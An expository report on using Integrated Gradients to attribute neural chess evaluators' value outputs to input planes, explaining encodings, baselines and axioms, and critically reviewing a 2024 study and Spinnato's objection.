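# Integrated Gradients on neural chess evaluators: what channel attributions of win probability show, and why they do not single out pieces

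## What does a neural chess evaluator take in, and what does it put out?

A neural chess evaluator is a neural network that receives a chess position as a block of numbers and returns an estimate of how the game will end. The best-known design is DeepMind's AlphaZero. Silver, Hubert and colleagues trained it on 44 million games against itself (*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, 2017), and it then beat the conventional engine Stockfish without losing any of 100 games. Stockfish at that time evaluated a position with a weighted sum of features such as material, pawn structure and king safety, so anyone could look up what each feature contributed, but a deep network doesn't directly provide such a breakdown.

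An attribution is the signed share of an output that a method credits to one input or group of inputs. Integrated Gradients computes attributions by adding up gradients along a path from a reference input to the actual one. *Representation Matters for Mastering Chess* (Czech, Blüml and colleagues, 2023; conference version 2024) used it to find out which kinds of input drive the evaluation of an AlphaZero-style network. Spinnato (2025), in *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP*, called the result coarse because it credits whole categories of input rather than individual pieces on the board. Judging this criticism requires knowing what the inputs are and what number the method divides among them.

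### From a board to a stack of planes

The network takes in a position as a stack of planes rather than a list of pieces. A plane, called a channel in image processing, is an 8×8 grid of numbers that carries one kind of information. For example, one plane might hold a 1 on every square where the player to move has a rook and a 0 everywhere else. An entry is the number at one square of one plane. Computers represent colour photographs in much the same way, with three grids for red, green and blue, but a chess position needs more grids.

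There are 12 piece planes, one for each of the six piece types for each player. The papers call the player to move P1 and the opponent P2, whatever their colours. When Black is to move, Black's pieces go into the P1 planes and the board is turned round, so that P1's pawns always advance in the same direction and the network doesn't have to learn every pattern twice. The plane for P1's rooks therefore holds the rooks of whichever colour is to move.

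Some facts about a position don't belong to any one square, such as the right to castle and the number of moves since the last capture or pawn move (the no-progress count). Designers write each of these facts on all 64 squares of its own plane, called a broadcast plane. Counts also need scaling, because a move number of 56 would be far larger than the ones and zeros in other planes. In *Learning to Play the Chess Variant Crazyhouse Above World Champion Level*, Czech, Willig and colleagues (2019) describe an earlier version of the same engine, built for crazyhouse, a variant in which captured pieces return to the board. They divided the move number by 500 and the no-progress count by 40, and a small test network then gained 9.2% in move-prediction accuracy with one training algorithm and 2.3% with another. The later chess networks scale their counts to the range from −1 to 1.

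### One endgame in two encodings

Czech and colleagues use an endgame that N. Miller played against A. Saidy in 1971 as a test case. White, to move, has a king on d5 and a bishop on f1. Black has a king on d7, a bishop on e3 and pawns on c5 and g3. White resigned, although the position is a draw. The bishops move on squares of opposite colours, so Black's bishop can never challenge White's control of c4 and g2, the next squares in the black pawns' path.

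The paper compares an older encoding of 39 planes (2,496 entries) with an extended one of 52 planes (3,328 entries). Both encodings of this endgame are shown below.

| Planes | 39-plane encoding | 52-plane encoding | Contents in the Miller–Saidy endgame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piece planes | 12 | 12 | P1: king d5, bishop f1. P2: king d7, bishop e3, pawns c5 and g3. Seven planes empty |
| En-passant square | 1 | 1 | Empty |
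| Last-move planes (origin and target squares of the last eight moves) | 16 | 16 | Empty if the program receives only the position and no game record |
| Repetitions, castling rights, no-progress count, flag for the Chess960 variant (broadcast) | 8 | 8 | All 0 |
| Colour, total move count (broadcast) | 2 | none | 1 on every square for White; the scaled move number on every square |
| Piece masks (all pieces of one player) | none | 2 | P1: d5, f1. P2: d7, e3, c5, g3 |
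| Checkerboard pattern | none | 1 | Alternating squares |
| Checkers (pieces giving check) | none | 1 | Empty |
| Material difference, by piece type (broadcast) | none | 5 | Pawns −2 before scaling, the rest 0 |
| P1's material count, by piece type (broadcast) | none | 5 | Bishops 1 before scaling, the rest 0 |
| Opposite-coloured bishops (broadcast) | none | 1 | 1 on every square |

Six of the 768 entries in the piece planes hold a 1. Everything else a human player would notice at a glance (Black is two pawns up, the bishops run on opposite colours) is only implicit in the 39-plane version, so the network has to work it out. The extended version encodes it directly. Czech and colleagues acknowledge that the added planes contain nothing that the old ones did not imply, but they argue that the planes spare the network some computation. In their tests, the change raised the Elo rating by about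 100 points.

Two planes were removed. One encoded whether White or Black was to move. Removing it was sensible because White wins more often than Black, so a network given the colour can favour White regardless of the position. The other held the total move count. The no-progress count was kept because the fifty-move rule depends on it. Both encodings include less history than AlphaZero's, which has 119 planes and stores the piece positions of the last eight board states in full.

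With the new planes, a single piece also affects many more input entries. Removing White's bishop from f1 changes one entry in the 39-plane encoding, from 1 to 0. In the 52-plane encoding it changes 194 entries: one in the bishop plane, one in the piece mask, and all 64 in each of three broadcast planes (the bishop difference, the bishop count and the flag for opposite-coloured bishops). Broadcast planes make up 19 of the 52 planes, so 1,216 of the 3,328 entries hold only 19 separate numbers.

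### Move probabilities, value and centipawns

The first of the network's two outputs is the policy, a probability for each possible move. AlphaZero's policy covers 4,672 moves (73 kinds of move from each of 64 squares). The program sets the probabilities of illegal moves to zero and rescales the rest so they sum to one. The policy helps the program choose moves, but the attributions discussed in this report do not use it.

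The second output is the value, v, a number from −1 to +1. AlphaZero's training scores a finished game as +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and the value is the network's estimate of that score from the side of the player to move. In their extended networks, which carry the suffix FX, Czech and colleagues replaced the single number with a prediction of three probabilities, W for a win, D for a draw and L for a loss, plus an estimate of how many half-moves remain. The old value follows directly, because the expected score is (+1)·W + 0·D + (−1)·L:

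v = W − L

Value is therefore not the probability of winning, though people often speak as if it were. A sharp position with W = 0.30, D = 0.50 and L = 0.20 and a safe one with W = 0.10, D = 0.90 and L = 0 both have a value of 0.10, but the chance of winning is three times as high in the first. A method that explains v cannot distinguish the two positions, and if an added piece raises W and L by the same amount, v does not change.

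The Miller–Saidy endgame shows the same ambiguity for a negative value. The default network evaluates it at −0.4940 and the FX network at −0.2304, while the correct value is 0. A value of −0.4940 is equally consistent with a forecast of no wins, 50.6% draws and 49.4% losses and with one of 25% wins, 0.6% draws and 74.4% losses. Explaining the chance of winning therefore requires applying the attribution method to W itself.

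Conventional engines use another unit. They report centipawns, hundredths of a pawn, with positive numbers for White, and the scale has no upper limit. Spinnato converts them to a number between 0 and 1 with a logistic curve that comes from the chess site Lichess:

p(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−βs)), with β ≈ 0.00368

Here s is the score in centipawns. An equal position gives a win probability of 0.50, an advantage of 100 centipawns gives about 0.59, and 300 gives about 0.75. The curve is designed to flatten towards the ends. According to Lichess, a loss of 300 centipawns is a major blunder in an equal position but nearly irrelevant in a decided one. Dropping from 0 to −300 lowers the win probability by 25 percentage points, while dropping from +1,000 to +700 lowers it by fewer than five.

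Spinnato describes p as the probability that White wins, yet assigns 0.5 to a board with only two kings, where nobody can win. The number makes sense as an expected score that counts a draw as half a point, W + D/2, which equals (1 + v)/2. On that reading, a p of 0.59 corresponds to a value of about 0.18 for White. A share of 0.10 on Spinnato's scale would be 0.20 on the value scale, with the sign flipped when Black is to move, because v is measured from the mover's side and p always from White's.

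The curve also depends on who is playing. Lichess fitted it to games among players rated 2300. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) equates a Stockfish score of +3 with a winning probability of over 99%, while the Lichess curve gives 75%. A Lichess forum post, *Which centipawn calculation algorithm is Lichess currently using?*, raises a similar discrepancy with Stockfish's documentation, which equates +1.00 with a 50% chance of winning and hardly any chance of losing. The most likely explanation is that strong engines convert advantages that people fail to convert. β is therefore a convention, and a different β would change the size of every attribution computed through the curve.

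### Three designs

AlphaZero's network is convolutional. In a convolutional layer, each new number at a square depends on the 3×3 block of squares around it, across all planes. The crazyhouse paper by Czech and colleagues describes the AlphaZero network as one such layer followed by 19 residual blocks of two layers each, with 256 channels throughout. A residual block adds its input back to its output. Information travels one square per layer, so a rook on a1 can affect the computation at a8 only after seven layers. The planes, however, are mixed in the first layer. After that, no internal number corresponds to the "P1 rooks" or "P2 pawns" plane alone, so a method that attributes the output to those planes has to trace it back to the input.

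AlphaVile, the new architecture from Czech, Blüml and colleagues, combines convolutional and transformer blocks. Most are light convolutional blocks borrowed from MobileNet, a design for image recognition on small devices. The few transformer blocks placed between them use attention, which lets each square draw information from every other square in a single step, with weights that the network computes separately for each position. The tiny and small versions have one transformer block, and the normal and large versions have two, out of 26 blocks in total in the normal version. The transformer blocks add little. In the team's own comparison at roughly equal speed, the version with two transformer blocks reached a loss of 1.1887 and the version with none reached 1.1901, a difference well within the margin of error.

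Spinnato calls the model behind the earlier attributions an "AlphaZero-style transformer". That label overstates the role of the two blocks. It is wrong for the paper's single-position attributions, including the Miller–Saidy endgame, because those come from purely convolutional networks.

A third design drops convolution and treats each square as a token, the unit a language model uses for a word or part of a word. Leela Chess Zero, the open-source successor to AlphaZero, uses this design. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied a version with 15 layers and 109 million parameters in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. In the networks of Monroe and Chalmers, each of the 64 tokens is a list of 112 numbers, some of which encode the square's occupant in the current position and the seven before it. The tokens hold much the same information as a stack of planes, but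 grouped by square instead of by kind of fact.

Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) report in *Chessformer* that their square-token network added over 100 Elo points to Leela, which went on to win several tournaments in fields that included Stockfish. They also argue that square tokens make the network easier to interpret, because internal activations stay attached to squares. But attributions to the input don't automatically credit pieces. Each token mixes the square's present occupant with its past occupants and with castling rights, so someone has to decide which of those numbers count as "the piece".

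### What the attributions explain

In play, these networks are combined with a search. AlphaZero's tree search examines some 80,000 positions per second and averages the network's values over the continuations it explores. Attribution studies of the network leave out the search and divide the network's value for a single position among its inputs. Leela's network is strong even without search, and Jenner and colleagues put its rating at over 2600 on Lichess when it plays by its policy alone. Still, explaining the network's value does not explain the engine's final evaluation, which may differ once the search has found a tactic. Spinnato instead explains Stockfish scores computed after a search, which lasts five seconds for the position itself and a tenth of a second for each altered copy. A disagreement between the two kinds of attribution could therefore come from the search as easily as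 from the method.

Attributions can also be computed for one position or averaged over many. Czech and colleagues computed them for the Miller–Saidy endgame alone, using an input of all zeros as the baseline, but their main result is each plane's average attribution over many positions. The attributions for the single endgame bear on why that position received −0.23. The averages describe what the network tends to rely on across a collection of games, but they can hide a plane's effect in individual positions. If the plane of the opponent's bishops receives −0.2 in one position and +0.2 in another, its average is zero, although it mattered in both.

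Spinnato's objection conflates two losses of detail, crediting planes instead of pieces and averaging over positions. Either can occur without the other, since a researcher can report attributions plane by plane for a single position or average the contribution of knights on e5 over a million games.

In a position from Monroe and Chalmers, Black is to move and can trap a white rook on b3 by pushing a pawn to b4, but only because White's own pawn stands on b2. With that pawn on the board, their largest network gives Black 40.3% wins and 5.6% losses, a value of 0.347. Removing the pawn improves Black's material balance but lowers the value to 0.119. The white pawn on b2 is therefore worth 0.228 to Black in this position, which no average over White's pawns would show.

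## How does Integrated Gradients divide an evaluation among its inputs?

Integrated Gradients (IG) uses gradients to divide an evaluation among its inputs. The gradient of an output contains, for each input entry, the rate at which the output changes when that entry changes slightly and all the others stay fixed. Backpropagation, which is also used to train the network, computes these rates for all 3,328 entries in a single backward pass. Another way to measure what a piece contributes, such as White's pawn on b2, is to remove it and evaluate the position again. But this requires another evaluation for each piece, and the effects measured one at a time don't generally add up to the whole evaluation.

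### Why a plain gradient misleads

The simplest gradient-based attribution multiplies each entry by its gradient. This is exact for a weighted sum of features, like Stockfish's old evaluation, because the gradient with respect to each feature is its weight. But a network's value cannot exceed +1, so it flattens as a win becomes nearly certain.

Suppose the value is tanh(0.9n), where n is the number of extra queens the mover has and tanh is an S-shaped function whose values lie between −1 and +1. With three extra queens, the value is 0.991, but the curve is nearly flat there, with a slope of 0.016 per queen. Multiplying that slope by three gives the queens a total of 0.048, less than 5% of the value, even though the value depends only on queens.

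*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), which introduced IG, gives the starker example of f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit, even though the output would be 0 if x were 0. IG instead starts from a reference input, the baseline, and adds up the gradients along the path to the actual input, including the stretch where the output is still rising.

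### The formula and the computation

The attribution of entry i is

IG_i = (x_i − x'_i) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x' + α(x − x')) dα

Here f is the output to explain, x is the actual input and x' is the baseline. The number α runs from 0 to 1 and marks a point on the straight line from x' to x. At α = 0.25, for example, every entry is a quarter of the way from its baseline value to its actual value. The term ∂f/∂x_i is the gradient of f with respect to entry i at that point. Because α covers an interval of length 1, the integral is the average gradient along the line. An entry's attribution is therefore its change from the baseline times the average effect on f per unit of change.

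In the ReLU example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line from 0 to 2 and 0 over the second half. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the change in x, which is 2, gives x the full credit of 1.

A computer replaces the integral with a sum over a finite number of steps, m:

1. Choose the output f, for example the value v or the win probability W.
2. Choose the baseline x'.
3. Choose m and build the m blended inputs x' + (k/m)(x − x'), for k = 1 to m.
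4. Compute the gradient of f at each blended input.
5. Average the m gradients entry by entry, and multiply each average by x_i − x'_i.
6. Add up all the attributions and compare the total with f(x) − f(x').

The last step relies on completeness, the property that the attributions sum to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline:

Σ IG_i = f(x) − f(x')

Over a tiny stretch of the line from the baseline to the input, the output changes by the sum of each entry's gradient times its movement. Adding up the stretches gives the total change in output. IG does this addition separately for each entry, so the entries' attributions sum to that total.

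Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network whose output varied more sharply. A won chess position can also need many steps. For the three queens, 20 steps give a total of 0.925 instead of 0.991, an error of almost 7%, because the gradient falls steeply along the line and the sum samples it at the end of each step. With 100 steps the total is 0.978.

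This check tests only whether the attributions have the right sum. An attribution that credited one of the three queens with 0.991 and the other two with nothing would also pass.

Integrated Gradients also needs the output to have a well-defined gradient at almost every point of the line, which the original proof did not guarantee (Lerma and Lucas, 2021, *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*). For example, the function max(x, y) has a kink, and so no gradient, wherever x equals y, which includes every point on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Chess inputs are prone to such ties because, with an all-zero baseline, every occupied piece entry has the same value α at each point of the line. However, the weights in a trained network are rarely so evenly matched that a kink follows the line exactly, so this is unlikely to matter much in practice.

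### A queen against a rook

A toy evaluator with two inputs shows the whole calculation. Let q be 1 if the mover has a queen and r be 1 if the opponent has a rook, and let

f = tanh(0.9q − 0.5r)

With both pieces on the board, f = tanh(0.4) ≈ 0.380, a moderate advantage for the mover. Take (0, 0), the board without either piece, as the baseline. On the line from there to (1, 1), both inputs equal α, so the gradient with respect to q is 0.9 × (1 − tanh²(0.4α)) and the gradient with respect to r is −0.5 times the same bracket. The bracket averages tanh(0.4)/0.4 ≈ 0.950 along the line. Hence:

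IG_q = 1 × 0.9 × 0.950 ≈ +0.855

IG_r = 1 × (−0.5) × 0.950 ≈ −0.475

The two attributions add up to 0.380, as completeness requires. Multiplying each input by its gradient at the final position would have given +0.770 and −0.428, which add up to only 0.342.

If the baseline is instead (0.5, 0.5), half a queen against half a rook, the output there is already tanh(0.2) ≈ 0.197, so only 0.183 remains to divide. Each input moves by 0.5 instead of 1, and the bracket averages 0.913. The queen receives 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.913 ≈ +0.411 and the rook −0.228. Changing only the baseline has cut the queen's credit by more than half.

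Here are the results for these two baselines and two others:

| Baseline (q, r) | Output at the baseline | Queen's attribution | Rook's attribution | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | +0.855 | −0.475 | 0.380 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.197 | +0.411 | −0.228 | 0.183 |
| (0.5, 0.9) | 0 | +0.427 | −0.047 | 0.380 |
| (1, 0) | 0.716 | 0 | −0.336 | −0.336 |

In the last row, the baseline (1, 0) already contains the queen, so the queen receives zero. Any entry with the same value in the baseline and the input receives zero, however much the output depends on it, because the factor x_i − x'_i is zero. The enemy rook therefore receives the whole difference between the mover's evaluation at the baseline and the lower one at the input.

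### The axioms, and how far they single out the method

Sundararajan and colleagues justified IG with axioms, properties that they thought any attribution should have, because they distrusted experimental tests. If someone scrambles the pixels with the highest attributions and the network's score drops, the attributions may be right, or the network may simply never have met such a picture in training. Their axioms, in plain words, are these:

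- Sensitivity has two parts. If the input and the baseline differ in one entry only and the outputs differ, that entry must get some credit. An entry that never affects the output must get none.
- Implementation invariance means that two networks with the same output for every possible input must have the same attributions, whatever their internal design.
- Linearity means that if an output is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs. Since v = W − L, an entry's attribution for the value is its attribution for the win probability minus its attribution for the loss probability.
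- Completeness is the sum rule from the previous section's definition of a full account: nothing left over, nothing counted twice.
- Symmetry applies to two entries that anyone could swap without changing the output. If they also have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they must get equal credit, as the three extra queens do at 0.330 each. In a real chess network hardly any entries are interchangeable, since a queen on d4 does different work from one on a1.

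The paper also argued that IG is the only method of its kind with these properties. It first argued that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, linearity, completeness and the second part of sensitivity. Path methods add up gradients along a route from the baseline to the input, whether or not the route is straight. The paper then argued that the straight line is the only route that preserves symmetry. Later work found both steps faulty.

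The first argument borrows a theorem about sharing the cost of a joint project. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, note that costs in that theory never fall when somebody demands more, so nobody's share is negative. A network's output can fall as well as rise (an enemy rook lowers the value), and once negative shares are possible, routes that double back satisfy the same axioms. To repair the argument, Lundstrom and colleagues add an axiom called non-decreasing positivity: if moving entries from the baseline towards the input never lowers the output, no entry may receive negative credit. The axioms then allow only routes on which no entry reverses direction, and averages over such routes. These averages still include the Shapley value, the basis of SHAP, which averages over every order of switching the entries from their baseline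 values to their actual ones.

Lerma and Lucas dispute the second step. They observe that symmetry only constrains entries that start equal to each other and end equal to each other. The path can curve in all other entries, and they construct a curved path that satisfies the axiom. They call this counterexample artificial and see no reason to give up the straight line, which is still the simplest choice.

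Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, then found sets of axioms that only IG satisfies. One set starts from methods that follow a single route without reversals, and requires symmetry and affine scale invariance, meaning that changing an input's units must not change the attributions. For example, dividing the no-progress count by 100 instead of 40 should not change the attributions, provided that the baseline and the network's weights change to match. Another set drops the restriction to routes and requires, among other things, that credit be proportional to the size of each input when the output depends only on the sum of the inputs.

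So the uniqueness result holds only if one accepts the extra axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn themselves think it unlikely that a single best attribution method exists. None of the axioms determines the baseline, which changed the answer in the queen-and-rook example more than anything else did.

### What a baseline means on a chessboard

*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) treats the need for an explicit baseline as a possible advantage, because researchers have to state the question they are asking. It also warns that an average state may never occur in reality. Both points apply to chess. Czech and colleagues used an all-zero baseline for the Miller–Saidy endgame and the mean of all validation inputs (positions held back from training) for their averages.

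An all-zero input is a board with no pieces, not even kings, which no game can reach. It also lacks castling rights, material counts and, in the extended encoding, the checkerboard pattern. Spinnato's reference keeps both kings on the board. With an all-zero baseline, only nonzero entries can receive credit. In the Miller–Saidy endgame that leaves 236 of the 3,328 entries: six for the pieces, six in the piece masks, 32 in the checkerboard plane and 192 in three broadcast planes. The empty piece entries for a vacant square get no credit, even when the vacancy matters a great deal, for instance because it opens a file for a rook. Lundstrom and colleagues describe the same problem in images, where the black pixels of a blackbird get no credit for the network's recognising the bird if the baseline is black.

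A baseline that averages many positions is even less like a real board, because it contains fractions of pieces. If the mover's king stands on g1 in 40% of the positions, the entry for g1 is 0.4, and the remaining 0.6 is spread over other squares. The 64 entries of each player's king plane still add up to 1. Attributions to this plane therefore reflect where the king stands compared with its usual squares, whereas attributions against a zero baseline also reflect the king's presence on the board.

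Absent pieces can now receive credit too. In the toy evaluator, if the position has the queen but no enemy rook, (1, 0), and the baseline is (0.5, 0.5), the missing rook receives +0.185 because the baseline contains half a rook and the position contains none. If the checkerboard plane has the same pattern in every position, it equals its own mean and must receive exactly zero against the mean baseline, but it may receive a large attribution against an all-zero baseline. Attributions from the two baselines therefore should not be presented as if they measured the same thing.

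The usual advice is to choose a neutral baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend an input that conveys no signal and gives an output near zero, such as a black image. *WOMBAT* (2026), a benchmark for attributions on molecules, justifies its all-zero baseline by checking that none of its networks detects a pattern in it. The same check is easy to do for a chess network by running it on an empty board and reading the value it outputs.

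A neutral output isn't enough to determine the attributions, though. In the table above, the baselines (0, 0) and (0.5, 0.9) both have an output of exactly zero, and the attributions have the same sum, but the rook's attribution is −0.475 with one and −0.047 with the other. This is a difficulty for Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), who argue in *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* that a baseline belongs on the decision boundary, where a classifier scores the classes equally. Their algorithm samples the boundary and then picks one point for each input, so the attributions depend heavily on the rule for picking. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025), a paper on medical data, narrows the choice further. Its ideal baseline has a neutral prediction and differs from the input only in the features responsible for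 the original prediction. In chess, that would be a balanced position as close as possible to the actual one.

Cui and Fan (2026) take the opposite view in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*. They argue that researchers should fix the baseline input at all zeros and accept whatever the network outputs there, because finding an input that produces a given output is very hard. An object detector, for example, still draws boxes on a completely black image, and those boxes become the reference. This rule is clear, and completeness holds whatever the baseline output is. But the attributions then explain the difference from an output that has no natural meaning, and in chess nobody can say what the correct value of an empty board would be.

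Choosing the reference input by its output raises a separate problem in chess, because inputs with the same value can have different win probabilities. Martino and Tschiatschek (2026), in *FRInGe*, define "no information" for image classifiers as equal probability for every class, then alter the input step by step until the prediction approaches that state. For win, draw and loss, that state would be one third each, with a value of 0. A board with two bare kings also has a value of 0, but its win probability is 0 rather than 0.33.

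Averaging over several baselines reduces the dependence on any one of them, but it changes the attributions' total. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) draws its baselines from points along the straight line. The attributions then sum to the output minus the average output along the line, rather than the output at the starting point. If every point is equally likely, the total for the queen and the rook drops from 0.380 to 0.185.

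### Half a bishop on f1

The line between two sensible end points may still pass through inputs that make no sense. A piece is either on a square or not, yet halfway from the empty board to the Miller–Saidy endgame, White has half a bishop on f1 and half a king on d5. The network's training data included fractional values for scaled counts, which occur in ordinary play, but no fractional pieces.

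Suppose one evaluator computes q × r and another computes q² × r. They agree on every real board, where q and r are each 0 or 1. Yet with a zero baseline, IG divides the first evaluator's output equally between q and r, while it gives q two thirds of the second's output and r one third. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show that for products of powers, each input's share is proportional to its exponent. The different attributions don't violate implementation invariance, since the two evaluators differ on boards with fractional values. But two chess networks could play identically and still have different attributions because they respond differently to fractional boards, which can't occur in a game.

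Language models have the same problem, since text consists of discrete words that the model represents as lists of numbers. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) compares a gradient method with a version that integrates from an all-zero baseline, and finds that integration gives far too much influence to words early in the text and obscures the word that decides the answer. It attributes this to the part of the line that lies outside what the model has learned to process. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses a mask marker as the baseline instead of zeros. Its model is trained on text in which words are constantly replaced with this marker, so the marker has come to mean "no information here".

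Zero is a better baseline for chess networks than for most language models. A zero in a piece entry already means that the piece isn't there, and the network was trained on millions of positions containing such zeros. However, its training did not include inputs where every entry is zero or where entries have values between 0 and 1.

Rounding each input to the nearest valid value is one response, but as Niwarthana, Tan and Rajapakse (2026) object in *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths*, individually valid values can form a combination that never occurs. A chessboard rounded square by square could easily end up with two white kings. The paper studies genetic variants, each of which takes the value 0, 1 or 2. Its network looks up a learned list of numbers for each value and has no entry for 0.5, so the straight line between two genotypes is undefined.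 Drawing the line between the learned lists instead makes the calculation possible, but the paper reports large and erratic gradients in the regions without data.

The path therefore runs through the genotypes of real people. The algorithm links each genotype in the training data to its nearest neighbours, measured by the number of variants that differ, and finds the shortest chain from a healthy person's genotype to the patient's. It then integrates along each link and adds up the results. Completeness still holds because each link starts where the last one ended, so the intermediate outputs cancel. In tests that removed or restored the top-ranked variants, this method did better than both ordinary IG and the rounding method.

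The chess equivalent would be a chain of positions from actual games, with fractional pieces only on the short links between neighbours. These links would still pass through unobserved inputs, and some would be long if the collection of games were sparse. Niwarthana and colleagues' method also lacks symmetry, since two equally important variants may change on different links and receive different credit. It isn't implementation-invariant either, because it works with learned lists, but a chess network that takes its planes directly would avoid this problem.

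## What did the 2024 study find, plane by plane?

Czech, Blüml and Kersting began the study as a test of whether transformers would strengthen an AlphaZero-style engine. In *Representation Matters*, their April 2023 preprint, they found that transformers largely did not. A pure vision transformer (a transformer designed for images) predicted 47.4% of expert moves, while AlphaZero's convolutional network predicted 59.4% at about the same speed. The hybrid network, AlphaVile, did not improve on AlphaZero's network either. The larger gain came from changing the input planes and the value head, an effect that they wrote "exceeded our expectations".

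The preprint contained no attributions. Czech and colleagues added them when they published the paper at ECAI 2024, a European AI conference, with Hedinn Steingrimsson as a fourth author. In that version, AlphaVile is about 30 Elo stronger than AlphaZero's network, which gives it an expected score of 54% against that network. The new planes and value head together add about 180 Elo, or an expected score of 74%. The attributions measure only how much each plane influences the network's evaluation, but Czech and colleagues claim in the abstract that the attributions confirm the effectiveness of the new planes.

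### Training and attribution

Unlike AlphaZero, these networks learned from games between people. The training data was KingBase Lite 2019, a free collection of more than a million games played since 2000 by experts rated above 2200. For each position, the network learned to predict the expert's move and the result of the game.

The training objective gave move prediction a weight of 0.988 and the game result a weight of 0.01. Czech and colleagues chose the low weight for the game result to reduce the risk of overfitting. All positions from one game share a single result, so a network can easily memorise results instead of learning to judge positions. Because move prediction had the much larger weight and the two outputs share most of the network's layers, move prediction did most to shape how the network processes its planes, although the attributions explain only the value output.

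The team applied Integrated Gradients to the value output, using the mean of all validation inputs as the baseline, and averaged the attributions for each plane. The paper does not specify how many positions they averaged over, how many steps they used to approximate the integral, or whether the attributions came from one training run or several.

The averages are signed, since the charts have bars both above and below zero. It is less clear whether each bar is the mean of a plane's channel totals or that mean divided by the plane's 64 squares. CrazyAra is the engine project behind the paper, and its release page for *Checkmating One, by Using Many* offers the trained models for download but does not document the attribution calculation.

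Completeness implies that the bars in two single-position charts in the appendix are means over the 64 squares rather than sums, assuming the network received only the position and no game record. The older network's value is −0.4940 in the Miller–Saidy endgame and +0.4053 in a 1955 endgame between Kotov and Botvinnik. Both sets of attributions start from the same all-zero input, so their totals must differ by 0.8993. Without a game record, seven of the 39 planes contain nonzero entries in each endgame, and only those seven can receive credit. The axis labels end at ±0.01, so a bar of ±0.02 would run off the chart. If the bars were sums, the two totals could therefore differ by at most 2 × 7 × 0.02 = 0.28, far less than the required 0.8993, whereas means would fit easily within the axes.

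The dataset-wide charts probably follow the same convention, though nothing in the paper confirms it. If they do, a bar of 0.001 stands for a channel average of 0.064 on the value scale; otherwise it stands for 0.001, which would be negligible. Anyone who quotes the bars as shares of the evaluation without settling this could be off by a factor of 64.

### The findings

The 2024 study includes two dataset-wide charts, one for the 39-plane encoding and one for the 52-plane encoding. Their bars have no printed values, so the findings are mostly qualitative.

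In the old encoding, almost all of the largest bars in both directions belong to the piece planes. Czech and colleagues do not list each plane's sign in the text, but they connect the signs to the expectation that more enemy pieces make the position worse for the player to move. They write that more enemy pieces go with a "lower value loss". They presumably meant a lower value, because value loss is the network's prediction error and there is no obvious reason why extra enemy pieces should reduce it.

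In the extended encoding, the most influential new planes are the two piece masks, each marking all of one player's pieces. The material counts, the material differences, the checkerboard, the plane of checking pieces and the flag for opposite-coloured bishops all rank lower.

The 16 planes for the last eight moves have little influence. This makes sense for an evaluation, because under the rules of chess, the past matters only through castling rights, en passant captures, repetitions and the fifty-move rule, each of which has its own planes. The move history may still help the policy, which the attributions don't cover. An expert's next move often depends on the opponent's last one, for instance when there is a piece to recapture.

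The paper also reports that the colour plane has little importance, "as shown in the second graph". This finding can only come from the first graph, because the second covers the extended encoding, which has no colour plane. The label for colour is struck through in the second graph.

Even for the colour plane, a small bar is weak evidence that the plane has little effect. The plane holds ones when White is to move and zeros when Black is, so its mean is close to 0.5. If the network adds a bonus for White, the plane receives positive credit when White is to move and negative credit when Black is, and the two nearly cancel in the average. The team removed the plane because it feared such a bonus, which a signed average would probably not show.

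Czech and colleagues note the same problem with the king planes, which also have small bars. They warn that the small bars "may be misleading", because the king is always on the board and its position can raise or lower the value. The bars could therefore be small even if the network's evaluation depends heavily on king safety.

The axis labels on the two charts also differ, reaching ±0.010 for the old encoding and only ±0.002 for the extended one, so bars of equal height represent attributions that differ by a factor of five. The paper does not explain this difference. One possible cause is that the extended encoding supplies the same facts several times, which splits the credit among more planes. Another is that the charts describe two separately trained networks.

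### Which network, and which output?

The study must have used two networks, because a first layer built for 39 planes cannot accept 52. The paper refers to them only as "the model". Spinnato describes the study as an analysis of a transformer's predictions of win probability, but nothing in the paper supports the claim that either network is a transformer or that it predicts win probability.

The evidence indicates that both the single-position attributions and the comparison of the two encodings came from convolutional networks. For the comparison, readers have to infer this by matching rows across tables. The 52-plane network has a combined loss of 1.1901 ± 0.0049, a move-prediction accuracy of 58.67% ± 0.17 and a computing time of 53.54 microseconds per position. The same numbers appear in the table on transformer blocks, in the row for a network without any such blocks. A table in the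 appendix of the full version by Czech and colleagues gives the same result for a network 18 blocks deep and 205 channels wide.

The dataset-wide charts may still come from AlphaVile, the hybrid network that most of the paper is about. In that case, the word "transformer" would be partly right.

The paper is clearer about the output, which it identifies as the value. If the 39-plane network has the original value head, as the default network in the appendix appears to, it produces a single number rather than a win probability, and no attribution method could recover the chance of winning from that number. The team could have attributed the FX network's win probability directly, but the paper reports no such analysis.

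A large attribution to the mask of the opponent's pieces might mean that these pieces reduce the mover's chance of winning (W), increase the mover's chance of losing (L), or both. Computing attributions for W and L separately would distinguish these cases.

### How much the new planes help

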